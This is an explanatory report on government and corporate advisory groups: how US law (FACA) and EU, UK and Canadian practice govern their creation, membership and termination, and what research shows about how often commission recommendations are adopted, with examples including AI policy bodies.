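# Advisory groups on emerging technology: what they have achieved and why many lapse without results

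## What is an advisory group, and what can it do?

An advisory group is a body that a government, public agency or company appoints to give it advice. At least some of its members come from outside the appointing organisation, and the group may recommend but not decide. Some are called committees and others councils, boards, panels, commissions or task forces, but the name is a poor guide to what a group may do. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* reports that 1,009 such groups were active in the US federal government in fiscal year 2015, on subjects from small-business trade to arthritis drugs.

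In this report, the sponsor is the organisation that appoints an advisory group and receives its advice. The mandate is the set of questions the sponsor wants the group to answer, and the charter is the document that sets the mandate, the membership and the group's lifespan.

### The missing power

An advisory group gives advice that no one is required to follow. Congress wrote this limit into the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs how federal advisory committees are formed, run and ended. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), their function "should be advisory only", and the responsible official or agency decides every matter they consider, unless a statute or presidential directive expressly gives a committee more power.

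Unlike an advisory group, a regulator makes or enforces binding rules. *Political and administrative control of expert groups* (Hesstvedt and Christensen, 2021) similarly distinguishes independent regulators and central banks, which have authority of their own, from expert groups, which neither carry out policy nor control public budgets. The European Union's AI Act has both kinds of body. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the rules together with national authorities. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum to advise them (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's 60 experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable general-purpose models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*), but the AI Office decides what happens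 next.

Standards bodies are easier to confuse with advisers, because nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. But a standards body writes and publishes a technical specification that companies can build to as soon as it is published. One organisation can be both adviser and standards body. The AI Act's Advisory Forum has 174 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, and a recital of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, provides for Europe's three main standards organisations to sit in it. They only advise in the forum, but they write standards in their own committees.

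Some task forces are made up only of officials. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. The members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) all hold federal posts: Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. FACA does not count a committee made up entirely of full-time federal employees as an advisory committee. Officials can use the powers of their own jobs to act on what they conclude, which outside advisers cannot do on their own authority. One of the force's vice chairs is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December the chairs and company leaders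 agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### The main kinds

A commission must deliver a final report by a deadline, and then it ends. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the political scientist Jordan Tama uses a stricter definition for the United States. He counts a panel only if it has two or more members, includes a private citizen, has purely informal advisory power and must report within four years. His main example is the Robb-Silberman Commission. President George W. Bush created it in February 2004, days after the head of the search for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction told Congress that he had found none. It reported in March 2005. Tama leaves out the commissions that draw up lists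 of military bases to close, because the president and Congress must accept or reject those lists without changing them, which gives the commissions more than advisory power.

A standing committee is meant to keep giving advice from term to term. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is one, but Trump's order of January 2025 ends it after two years unless the president extends it (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). A further order continued it that September (Federal Register, 2025). Its members are volunteers from outside government. Taylor (2026) reported that almost all of the first 13, whom Trump named in March 2026, were current or former chief executives of large technology companies, and that there were almost no university scientists.

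An official task force, such as the Super Intelligence Force, is not an advisory group as defined here, but it often works alongside one. At its first official meeting, the force commissioned PCAST to write a report on AI risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

International panels advise many governments at once. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research for the member states of the United Nations and has no authority over any country's emissions.

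Some companies set up boards to advise them on their own conduct. Google, for example, created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on the ethics of AI, and soon dissolved it. FACA applies only to groups that advise the president or federal agencies, so a company can give its board any charter it likes, or none.

### What they produce

Most advisory groups must give their sponsor a report. It usually sets out what the members believe to be true (findings) and what they think somebody should do (recommendations). The Robb-Silberman report, for example, listed many intelligence failures and made 74 recommendations. A recommendation may concern a statute, a regulation, a grant or a single product, as when an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the agency approve a drug.

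A risk assessment is narrower and describes what could go wrong and how badly. The one PCAST is to write covers AI's effects on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what the task force calls "model control and accountability". Some groups write voluntary principles, which set out how companies or agencies should behave but carry no penalty. The accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same form; Trump has called it "morally binding". Other groups draft legal clauses that a legislature could pass unchanged, which saves the sponsor's lawyers work and leaves less room to weaken the proposal later.

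Some meetings produce no document beyond the minutes. FACA requires open meetings and public records but, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not address whether a committee must write a report. Members may still change an official's mind in conversation, but outsiders cannot then trace the effect.

### From report to result

Advice can pass through up to four stages: report, acceptance, implementation and result. Suppose, for example, that a health ministry appoints a commission on diagnostic software in hospitals. After a year the commission publishes its report, and recommendation 12 is that hospitals should notify a national register within ten days whenever such software contributes to serious harm to a patient. The commission then disbands, so none of its members is in office during the later stages.

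A government accepts a recommendation when the minister tells parliament that the government agrees with it. The minister may accept it "in principle" without finding any money, or accept it and add that, for example, the existing complaints procedure already does the job. Sometimes the sponsor has a reply duty, a legal obligation to answer the advice in public. A US president, for instance, has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction on a presidential committee's public report. Because reasons for inaction are enough, a sponsor can meet a reply duty and still reject every recommendation.

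Implementation means that somebody takes the recommended action. Two years later, the ministry might issue a regulation and pay for the register, and hospitals might begin to file notices. If the ministry instead made the notices voluntary or exempted private clinics, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had implemented recommendation 12.

The result is a law, rule, budget or practice that changed because of the advice, though it can be hard to tell whether the advice caused the change. If the ministry's lawyers had drafted the same regulation before the commission first met, the recommendation has been fully implemented, but the regulation is not a result of the commission's work. Advice can also have a result when the sponsor rejects it. If the ministry ignores recommendation 12 but hospital insurers read the report and start to demand the notices themselves, the advice has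 still changed practice.

Tama asked the officials involved whether Robb-Silberman had caused the reforms that followed it. Bush had ordered agency heads to tell his homeland security adviser, Frances Fragos Townsend, how they planned to carry out each proposal, and Townsend met them often to press those who resisted. Two proposals threatened existing agencies' turf: a national security service inside the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and a national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the first. Within a year both existed in some form. A Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission", and a senior FBI official agreed about the bureau's reforms. Both officials are unnamed and were recalling events from at least two years earlier, but the FBI official was conceding that the bureau had lost an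 argument, which is some reason to believe the account.

### Why sponsors appoint them

One legitimate reason to set up an advisory group is to gain expertise. Outsiders may already know much of the answer to a technical question that would take a sponsor's own staff a long time to work out. Two scholars whose work the Congressional Research Service summarises found that the FDA turns to its committees when in-house analysis is relatively costly and the political stakes are high. The link to political stakes suggests that sponsors seldom want expertise alone.

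A sponsor may also set up an advisory group to build agreement. If representatives of rival interests sit on one panel and sign the same report, much of the bargaining is done before the legislature takes up the issue. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Advisory Commissions Following Crises* lists consensus and reduced partisanship among the advantages a commission might offer Congress.

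Sponsors also want legitimacy, since opponents and the public may accept a policy more readily if it comes from people with no party interest in it. In three cases from Italian education policy, Galanti (2023) found that policymakers designed different committees to gain different kinds of legitimacy, some based on knowledge and others on bureaucratic or political standing.

An advisory group's legitimacy depends on its independence, but an independent group may recommend something its sponsor dislikes. Hesstvedt and Christensen studied how Norwegian governments try to influence their commissions, using 26 interviews and data on more than 400 commissions from 1990 to 2017. Politicians mostly acted beforehand, by narrowing the mandate and choosing members partly on partisan grounds, and very seldom interfered once a commission was at work. Civil servants exerted influence at both stages, often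 while serving in the commission's secretariat. In Washington, Democratic leaders similarly complained that the mandate Bush gave the Robb-Silberman commission kept it from examining how the White House itself had handled the intelligence on Iraq.

Delay is a less respectable motive for setting up an advisory group. Aucoin, in *Contributions of Commissions of Inquiry to Policy Analysis*, puts it first among the reasons commissions matter to governments, because ministers can postpone a decision and avoid being accused of doing nothing.

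Finally, a group can take the blame for failed policies. In *Bespoke scapegoats*, Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2023) asked why many governments created new scientific panels for Covid-19 when they already had public health agencies. They studied the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Italy, Poland and Uganda, and concluded that the panels served to excuse unpopular policies and to carry the blame if those policies failed. They call the study exploratory, and six cases cannot show how common the motive is. A government in a hurry might also create a new panel because its agencies are slow.

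### Do commissions bury problems or break deadlocks?

Some critics see commissions as political cover with little influence. Lloyd Cutler, who was White House counsel to two presidents, used to joke that a new president should respond to the first crisis by blaming his predecessor, to the second by appointing a commission, and to the third by preparing to leave office. Tama quotes Mark Fenster, who puts the influence of commissions somewhere "from marginal to nil", and cites Kenneth Kitts, who regards national security commissions as devices for damage control. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) describes another objection, that commissions are undemocratic because they move hard decisions from elected legislators to people whom voters cannot remove.

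Other commissions seem to have prompted action on stalled issues. Many observers credit Alan Greenspan's 1983 panel with ending a deadlock over Social Security, the US public pension system, and the 9/11 Commission with bringing about the 2004 law that created a director of national intelligence. In earlier research, Thomas Wolanin traced 99 commissions and found that the government acted on an important recommendation from roughly half.

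Tama argues that a commission can lead to reform even when a president appoints it to relieve pressure. Sceptics expect no reform in such cases because the president does not want it, and Tama accepts much of that premise. But he sees a commission's strength as political credibility more than technical knowledge. When a prestigious panel from both parties signs a unanimous report, politicians learn that its proposals are sound and safe to support, and their debate centres on the report. A disaster or scandal matters because it makes existing arrangements unpopular, so people in office need a proposal quickly. Tama finds that crisis commissions, which sponsors form after a disaster or scandal, often lead to change, while agenda commissions, which they form without one to advance a policy, usually do not. Panels appointed to deflect pressure therefore tend to bring more reform than those appointed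 to advance a policy.

He tested this on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration and the end of 2006, using statistical controls and eight case studies. That is better evidence than a list of famous successes, but it comes from one country and one field, and it leaves out standing committees. The finding is awkward for new technology, because a government that asks outsiders for advice on a technology before anything has gone badly wrong is appointing an agenda commission.

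## How are advisory groups formed, and who decides how long they last?

US law on advisory groups began with Congress trying to stop presidents from paying for them. In 1842, after President John Tyler appointed a commission to investigate corruption at the New York customs house, Congress barred spending on such commissions without a special appropriation. It passed a similar law in 1909, after Theodore Roosevelt created a panel to advise on the design of federal buildings. Neither law had much effect. By 1970, according to Feinstein and Hemel's *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020), a House committee estimated that the executive branch had more than 1,800 advisory bodies with over 20,000 members. Some legislators called them a "fifth branch" of government. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972.

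### From legal authority to expiry

Under the current text of the Act, U.S. Congress' *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022), a committee first needs legal authority from Congress, the president or the head of an agency. An agency head must find on the formal record that the committee would be in the public interest, consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees all federal advisory committees, and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette.

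*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) distinguishes four ways to form a committee: Congress can require it, Congress can permit an agency to set it up, the president can order it, or an agency can create it under its own general powers. Of the 1,021 committees active in fiscal year 2023, Congress had required 58%, and presidential orders accounted for only 3%. Agencies must give the most justification for committees they create by choice. They must tell GSA why they need the committee and why their own staff, an existing committee or a public hearing could not do the job.

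An official must then file a charter before the committee may meet or take any action. The charter sets out the committee's objectives and duties, the official it reports to, the expected number of meetings, and the yearly cost in dollars and staff time. Agencies send charters to the House and Senate committees that oversee them, so Congress can learn of a new group before it first meets, but Congress would have to pass a law to block it.

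A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". When Congress requires a committee, it can specify the balance in the statute. For example, five of the ten advisers for one conservation area in western Colorado must live in or near three named counties. For a discretionary committee, which an official or agency chooses to create, the agency submits a plan to GSA showing how it will draw on a cross-section of people with an interest in the subject. The Act contains no formula for balance, and the appointing official largely decides which points of view count.

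The agency announces each meeting in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead. Anyone interested may attend, speak or file a statement, within reasonable rules, and the chair certifies detailed minutes. The president or the agency head can close part of a meeting but must give the reasons in writing. A federal employee, usually called the designated federal officer, must call or approve every meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it. Except on presidential committees, the officer also approves the agenda. These powers affect how long a group lasts in practice, because a committee cannot do any work if its officer never calls or approves a meeting.

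A committee ends after two years unless the president or the responsible official renews it, and each renewal lasts at most two years. Congress can set a different term in the statute that creates a committee. Even a permanent statutory committee must file a new charter every two years, and it may not do anything else until the charter is filed.

The General Services Administration (GSA) fills in the details of the Act by regulation. It updated its rules in 2024 for the first time since 2001, according to its *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*. In December 2025 it shortened them through *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), part of an effort to remove whatever the underlying statutes do not require. The balance plan and the 15-day notice come from the regulations, not the Act, so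 agencies may now have more freedom over both.

### Groups outside the Act

Officials can get outside views without these procedures in several ways. Besides groups made up wholly of federal employees, such as the Super Intelligence Force, the Act exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's committees for national security reasons. The Act also doesn't cover state and local advisory bodies or committees of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration. However, a separate section lets an agency use an academy committee's advice only if the agency did not control the committee.

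Congress can also exempt individual committees. The Congressional Research Service cites the eight regional fishery councils, which have their own statutory rules on notice and minutes and can hold emergency meetings at short notice. An official can also bring people together to hear their individual opinions, provided the official does not ask for collective advice.

The courts have narrowed FACA further. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover the American Bar Association committee that rated candidates for federal judgeships, although the Justice Department used that committee's advice. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled on the energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney had led. It held that outsiders may join the meetings of a panel that advises the president without bringing the panel under FACA, so long as they have no vote or veto. That ruling seems to allow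 the Super Intelligence Force to negotiate privately with the heads of AI companies.

### Who can end a committee

Whoever chose to create a committee can usually end it. An agency head can close a committee that the agency set up on its own authority, or let its charter expire. A president can do the same to one created by presidential order. Only Congress can abolish a committee that it required by statute, such as the National AI Advisory Committee. GSA calls presidential committees "non-discretionary" because the agency that houses one has no say in whether it exists, although the president does. Committees that Congress permits but does not require count as discretionary, because the agency decides whether to create them.

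Even people close to a committee can get its status wrong. In February 2025, the acting head of GSA ended a committee that had begun to study the responsible use of AI in government, one of many committees terminated that year. The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order* described it as statutory, which would have made the termination unlawful. But GSA had called it "a discretionary advisory committee" when renewing its charter the previous summer, in a notice listed in Justia's *General Services Administration July 3, 2024* (2024). The mistake is easy to make because all these committees operate under a statute, FACA, but a committee is protected only if a law requires that particular committee to exist.

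An agency cannot abolish a committee that Congress requires by law, but it can delay or weaken one. Congress required an advisory committee on Lake Eufaula in 2007, and the Defense Department did not start it until fiscal year 2015. Officials told the Congressional Research Service that a freeze on new committees and an internal disagreement about the members' ethics status had caused the delay. An agency usually supplies a statutory committee's staff and money, calls its meetings and picks its members, so it can also deprive the committee of resources or change its membership.

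Congress has occasionally closed these gaps. The Advisory Committee on Student Financial Assistance, which operated until 2015, had its own budget and staff of six. The education secretary chose only three of its eleven members, and the party leaders in Congress controlled the other eight appointments. A former congressional aide remembered it as an important source of guidance when Congress rewrote the law on higher education. Feinstein and Hemel regard it as an exception among federal committees.

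### Do advisers share the president's politics?

The Act requires balanced committees, which suggests that a committee's politics should not change much when the White House changes hands. To test this, Feinstein and Hemel drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who had served on federal advisory committees between fiscal years 1997 and 2017, leaving out panels that only review grants. They then searched a database that scores political donors from liberal to conservative based on the candidates they support, and found scores for 1,081 people in the sample.

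The advisers' politics followed the president's. When the presidency moved from a Democrat to a Republican, new appointees were about 0.6 points more conservative on a scale where most people fall between −2 and +2. That is roughly the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The views of Congress made no detectable difference, even on statutory committees, whose members' politics did not resemble those of the Congress that had created them.

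The study's main weakness is that 57% of the sample had too few recorded donations to be scored. Some of these people may be the neutral specialists the Act's drafters had in mind. The study therefore shows that politically active advisers change with the administration, but not whether the unscored majority do.

Feinstein and Hemel also found that departments relied on committees more when their career staff disagreed with the president. For 16 cabinet-level departments, they compared the number of policy committees created, the money spent on them and the number of meetings with a survey of civil servants' political views. Under a Republican president, a department with a liberal workforce held about 14 more policy committee meetings a year than it did under a Democrat; the average was 24. It also created about one extra policy committee every three years. The results for spending were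 more mixed. The data gave almost no support to other explanations, such as a shortage of resources or a wish to repair a damaged reputation. The survey dates from 2007 and 2008, so they had to assume that each department's politics stayed roughly the same for two decades, which is plausible but untested in their study.

They call the committees a "shallow state", a source of expertise that political appointees can use against the permanent civil service. Their four case studies ended differently:

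- **Women in combat.** In 1993 a Pentagon committee on women in the armed forces advised opening combat aviation to them at once, against the wishes of the Air Force's chief of staff. Defense Secretary Les Aspin adopted the substance of the advice within days. Under the next president the department let the committee's charter lapse for a month, then revived it with fewer than half as many members and six support staff instead of thirty.
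- **Lead poisoning.** Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention expected their advisory committee to recommend a lower threshold for acting on lead in children's blood. The health secretary under George W. Bush, Tommy Thompson, rejected three of the officials' nominees. He appointed, among others, a paediatrician who had testified as an expert for lead paint manufacturers. In 2005 the committee advised against the change. A committee with different members recommended it under Barack Obama, and the department halved the threshold in 2012.
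- **Family detention.** The Obama administration appointed a committee on the detention of migrant families. According to one member, immigration officials limited the documents the committee could see and the topics it could discuss. Its report of October 2016 called for an end to family detention in all but rare cases. The Trump administration did the opposite, never convened the committee and let its charter expire.
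- **Air pollution.** The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee is statutory. In 2018 Andrew Wheeler, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), replaced five of its seven members and disbanded a panel of specialists that had assisted it. The new committee then criticised the agency scientists' finding that fine particles in the air probably cause cancer. But it also asked Wheeler to restore the specialists, and he refused. The outcome was still open when Feinstein and Hemel wrote.

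The appointees got their way in the first two cases and the civil servants in the third. But appointees do not always want to overrule their staff. In 2001 the new head of the EPA doubted her agency's figures for the cost of removing arsenic from drinking water. She asked an advisory council to check them and adopted the strict limit after the council found them credible.

### What the auditors found

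The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for a more direct kind of influence, in which officials pressured members during a committee's work. For *Federal Advisory Committees* (Government Accountability Office, 2020), it examined 11 committees at the Commerce, Health and Treasury departments, reviewed records of 76 meetings and held six focus groups with members. It found no case of an official improperly steering a committee's decisions, and no focus group reported one. Many of the committees took precautions, such as restricting contact between members and officials outside meetings or keeping officials out of the drafting of advice, and two let members choose their own chair.

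GAO warns that the 11 committees may not be representative of all committees, and members may hesitate to admit to auditors that they gave way. Still, the finding is consistent with Feinstein and Hemel's. An official who has chosen the members and set the agenda has little need to interfere later, and audits of meetings would miss most of that earlier influence. Hesstvedt and Christensen saw politicians in Norway behave in much the same way.

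Compliance with the Act was patchier. Four of the 11 committees had failed to renew a charter, keep minutes or decide on their recommendations in open session. Cost reporting was worse, and GAO found that about 29% of the committees' entries in GSA's public database for 2017 and 2018 did not match the agencies' own records. Some committees had entered estimates to meet a deadline, some had made arithmetic or copying errors, and two could not explain the differences. Most of the mismatches were smaller than $10,000, and the total was only about 2% too low, mostly because of one large grant-review committee, but GAO put the gap for one vaccine committee at 14%. The figure of $373 million for all federal committees in fiscal year 2019 may therefore be about right, but the cost of a single committee, which an official would want to know before closing it, is much less certain. GSA has since ordered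 agencies to write down how they calculate costs. GAO lists all nine of its recommendations to agencies as implemented, but as of February 2026 Congress had not acted on its proposal to make committees post their documents online.

### Conflicts of interest and industry members

Federal ethics rules treat members who serve as individual experts differently from those who represent a group. Individual experts usually become special government employees, a category for part-time and temporary staff. Like other federal employees, they must disclose their financial interests and may not take part in a matter that affects their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. Representatives speak openly for a group such as a trade association or a union, so most of these rules do not apply to them.

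In *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making*, the Federation of American Scientists objects that experts must file the same disclosure form before every meeting, even if nothing has changed. It adds that agencies have trouble recruiting good people and publish no guidance on which conflicts of interest they will waive.

Conflicts of interest are hardest to handle with industry members. Someone who builds a product often knows better than anyone in government how it fails and what a rule would cost, and with a new technology there may be few other experts to ask. But that person may also lose money if the committee recommends a strict rule. Congress has sometimes given people seats because they have a stake in the outcome. Advisory committees on workplace safety, for example, must have equal numbers of members representing employers and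 workers. This arrangement works because the members declare their interests and the two sides' interests are opposed.

The disputes that Feinstein and Hemel describe mostly involve interests that were neither. Thompson's paediatrician sat on the lead committee as a medical expert. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists with EPA research grants from the agency's advisory panels, treating public funding as a conflict of interest. That month he also chose a chair for the clean air committee who had consulted for Exxon Mobil and the American Petroleum Institute. A conflict rule can therefore affect a committee's balance through the interests it counts.

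The balance requirement has been a poor remedy for one-sided membership. An environmental group sued over an Interior Department committee on oil and gas royalties, which it considered tilted towards the industry. A federal judge dismissed the challenge to the membership but allowed other claims under FACA to proceed, and the department then let the committee's charter expire. The same question of balance arises with PCAST's advice on AI. The council's technology executives know the subject, but few members have an opposing stake.

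### Other governments and companies

The European Commission sets the rules for its own expert groups. These rules, adopted in 2016, bind its departments but are not legislation. Departments must normally recruit outside members through a public call for applications and list each group in a public register. Members who serve as independent individuals must declare their interests, and organisations that represent interests must join the EU's lobbying register. The Commission can close a group it created on its own authority, but it cannot close the AI Act's Advisory Forum, because the European Parliament and the member states wrote the forum into law. The Commission still appoints most of the forum's members.

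Britain has no general statute like FACA. A minister can announce a review or a task force, name its members and set its deadline without filing a charter or opening its meetings to the public. For many standing bodies, a code on public appointments calls for an advertised competition and a panel to assess the candidates, but the minister makes the final choice. A few committees are set up by statute. Parliament created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs in 1971, and ministers must consult it before they change a drug's legal classification. A home secretary cannot simply abolish the council, but in 2009 the home secretary dismissed its chair, the pharmacologist David Nutt, who had publicly criticised the government's drug policy.

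Canadian ministers have similar freedom to appoint advisory panels. The cabinet appoints formal commissions of inquiry under the Inquiries Act. The Act lets commissioners summon witnesses, but the cabinet controls their deadlines. In 1997 it ordered the inquiry into the conduct of Canadian soldiers in Somalia to finish before the commissioners had examined all the events in their mandate.

Companies face the fewest rules. A company that sets up an advisory board on its own conduct does not have to balance the membership, disclose conflicts, publish minutes or fix a term. It can bind itself by contract or in its governing documents, but otherwise the executives being advised can dismiss the advisers. Google, for example, did not need anyone's permission to dissolve its council on AI ethics.

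## How often is their advice carried out?

Few rules on forming and ending advisory groups require anyone to record what became of the advice. The US General Services Administration collects performance data on more than 1,000 federal committees, but Mullan's *Advising the Executive Branch* found the data too inconsistent to show whether the committees are effective. Mullan wanted agencies to tell each committee why they had or had not followed its advice. Without such records, there is no government-wide success rate. The published rates each cover one kind of group, and the researchers did not all count the same thing.

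### One commission, three success rates

Suppose a government commission on delivery drones makes 40 recommendations. The government accepts 28 and implements 12 within three years. Officials had already planned eight of those 12 before the commission met, so only four would not have happened otherwise. The commission's success rate is 70% counting the recommendations accepted, 30% counting those implemented and 10% counting those that would not have happened otherwise. All three figures are correct, but a minister defending the commission would quote 70% and a critic 10%.

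Easy recommendations raise acceptance and implementation rates, the figures people usually quote. Suppose the commissioners had added 20 undemanding proposals that the government already meant to carry out, such as continuing a safety campaign, and it accepted and carried out all 20. Acceptance would rise to 48 of 60, or 80%, and implementation to 32 of 60, or 53%. The share with a result would fall to four of 60, about 7%, because the added proposals would have changed nothing.

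Most counts of implementation also rely on the sponsor's own account. If the ministry marks eight of the proposals it accepted as complete when it has only opened consultations on them, the reported implementation rate rises from 30% to 50%.

Counts can also be too low, because some recommendations take years to carry out. If the legislature passes a recommended drone law in the fifth year, a count taken after three years will list it as a failure. A later count would include the law, but other reports, accidents and ministers may have had as much to do with it as the commission. The share of recommendations fully implemented can also fall over time, as it did for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US panel on cyber security, where it went from 48% to about 35% in a year (Ma and Montgomery, 2025, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*).

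A percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight. One of the drone commission's four results might be a new safety regulator, and that reform alone could justify the commission's work.

### What researchers found about commissions

Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study of 99 commissions counted a commission as successful if the government acted on at least one important recommendation, and roughly half met that standard. This is a low bar. If every commission made ten important recommendations, and the government had a 7% chance of acting on each, independently of the rest, about half of the commissions would meet it. Wolanin's finding shows that some commissions matter, but governments could still have ignored most of what they proposed.

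Amy Zegart applied a much stricter test to 12 major commissions and task forces that examined US intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001. Erik Dahl describes her study in a set of reviews of Jordan Tama's book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*). Most of the panels reached much the same conclusions about the need for reorganisation, and the government did not carry out the vast majority of the proposals. This repetition makes the record look somewhat worse than it was, because one rejected reform can count as a failure for several panels. But it also means that ignorance of the advice can hardly explain the government's inaction.

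Tama studied 51 national security commissions and measured their impact in two ways. He checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main proposals, wholly or in part, within two years. He also asked commissioners, their staff and government officials to rate each commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). He interviewed 209 people in all. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95, just below the middle of the scale.

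Tama counts a reform as adopted if the president or Congress enacted it, even if agencies later carried it out badly. Adoption therefore requires more than acceptance but less than implementation. In his reply to the reviewers, he defends this measure on the grounds that commissions have usually disbanded before implementation starts and so cannot influence it, and that persuading politicians to adopt anything is an achievement for a body with no formal power. These reasons are fair if the aim is to judge commissions, but weaker if the aim is to learn what changed. For example, Congress created the post of director of national intelligence that the 9/11 Commission had proposed, but withheld much of the authority over budgets and staff that the commission had wanted.

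This choice explains part of the disagreement with Zegart, who required implementation. Tama attributes the rest to timing, because most of the panels Zegart studied worked in the 1990s, when no major crisis forced change. If he is right, their findings are consistent, and the 1990s panels failed in the way agenda commissions usually do.

#### The three conditions, and the rates of a half and 31%

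Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, found statistical evidence that a commission has more effect if a crisis prompted it, if the executive branch created it, and if its mandate is narrow. A president can appoint a panel within days, as George W. Bush did with the Robb-Silberman Commission, while Congress has to pass a law and then choose the members, by which time the pressure for reform may have eased. Panels that the executive creates also tend to be less polarised. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and then to campaign for what they agreed on. Tama also tested whether panels with more expertise have more impact, and concluded that political credibility matters more.

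Commissions created by Congress, which do worse on this evidence, are also common. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) counted 45 new national security panels since Bill Clinton took office in 1993, and Congress had created 29 of them. Across all subjects, Congress has set up more than 170 commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

*Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, draws two rates from Tama's work. Commissions that the executive branch created in response to a crisis saw about half of their recommendations "implemented" on average, and commissions without a crisis saw around 31% "fully adopted". Tama measured adoption, so the first rate is presumably a rate of adoption too, but it may include proposals that the government adopted only in part, which the second rate excludes. If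 so, some of the gap comes from the difference in definition. The comparison also combines two of Tama's conditions, since the more successful group had both a crisis and an executive sponsor. His statistical tests support the ranking of the two groups, but the gap of 19 percentage points does not isolate the effect of a crisis.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, objects to the interview scores, which came from between two and 20 people per commission, with a median of six. Johnson thinks the Aspin-Brown Commission of 1995–96, which scored 2.78, achieved more than a commission on terrorism under Paul Bremer, which scored 3.08. The government adopted none of the Bremer commission's main proposals in the following year and a half, while Johnson credits Aspin-Brown with changes including better management of satellite surveillance and publication of the total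 intelligence budget. Johnson worked for Aspin-Brown and is not a neutral judge, but the Bremer score is odd regardless. Tama answers that officials would have taken such less visible changes into account in their ratings, which is more reassuring for a commission with 20 ratings than for one with two.

The two-year limit can also decide whether a commission counts as a success. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September attacks Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, about 22 months after the report. If the attacks and the law had both come a year later, the commission would have missed the cut-off.

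President Bush rejected the main proposals of the 2006 Iraq Study Group, but advisers to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign told Tama that they had based their plan for leaving Iraq on the group's report. Glenn Hastedt, a reviewer of Tama's work, thinks Tama overreaches in counting this as influence. The objection has some force, because a candidate who already wanted to leave Iraq might have used a bipartisan report mainly as political cover. But providing cover would still count as influence under Tama's theory that commissions work largely by making existing ideas safe to support.

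A harder problem is that a crisis can produce both the commission and the reform. After an embassy bombing, a government may well spend more on embassy security with or without a panel. Comparing crisis commissions with agenda commissions shows which proposals governments adopt, but even with statistical controls it cannot show what they would have done without a commission. That requires close study of particular cases.

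### A commission appointed to deflect blame

The Robb-Silberman Commission is a good test of whether such advice is carried out, because few people expected it to change anything. George W. Bush was running for re-election when he appointed it, and many commentators concluded that its job was to shift the blame to the intelligence agencies. A New York Times editorial said the commission could have saved time and paper "by not publishing its report".

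The commission's best-documented effects are the two reorganisations described earlier, at the FBI and the Justice Department. They are strong evidence of its influence because it had no existing plan to endorse, and the people who would have had to write one mostly did not want it. A senior Bush administration official told Tama that the White House had not considered changes on that scale before the commission reported. The FBI director opposed one of the reorganisations, Justice Department officials disagreed among themselves about the other, and a counterterrorism official recalled that the opponents "had to be overruled". The two reforms are comparable to the four results in the drone example, not to the eight that officials had already planned.

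The commission's other effects are harder to separate from events around it. Its report influenced new standards for intelligence analysis and the appointment of "mission managers" to oversee all intelligence work on subjects such as North Korea and Iran. One intelligence official said that John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, had modelled his whole strategic plan on the report. But Congress had created his post after the 9/11 Commission, and he would have needed a plan in any case. These changes probably owe something to both commissions.

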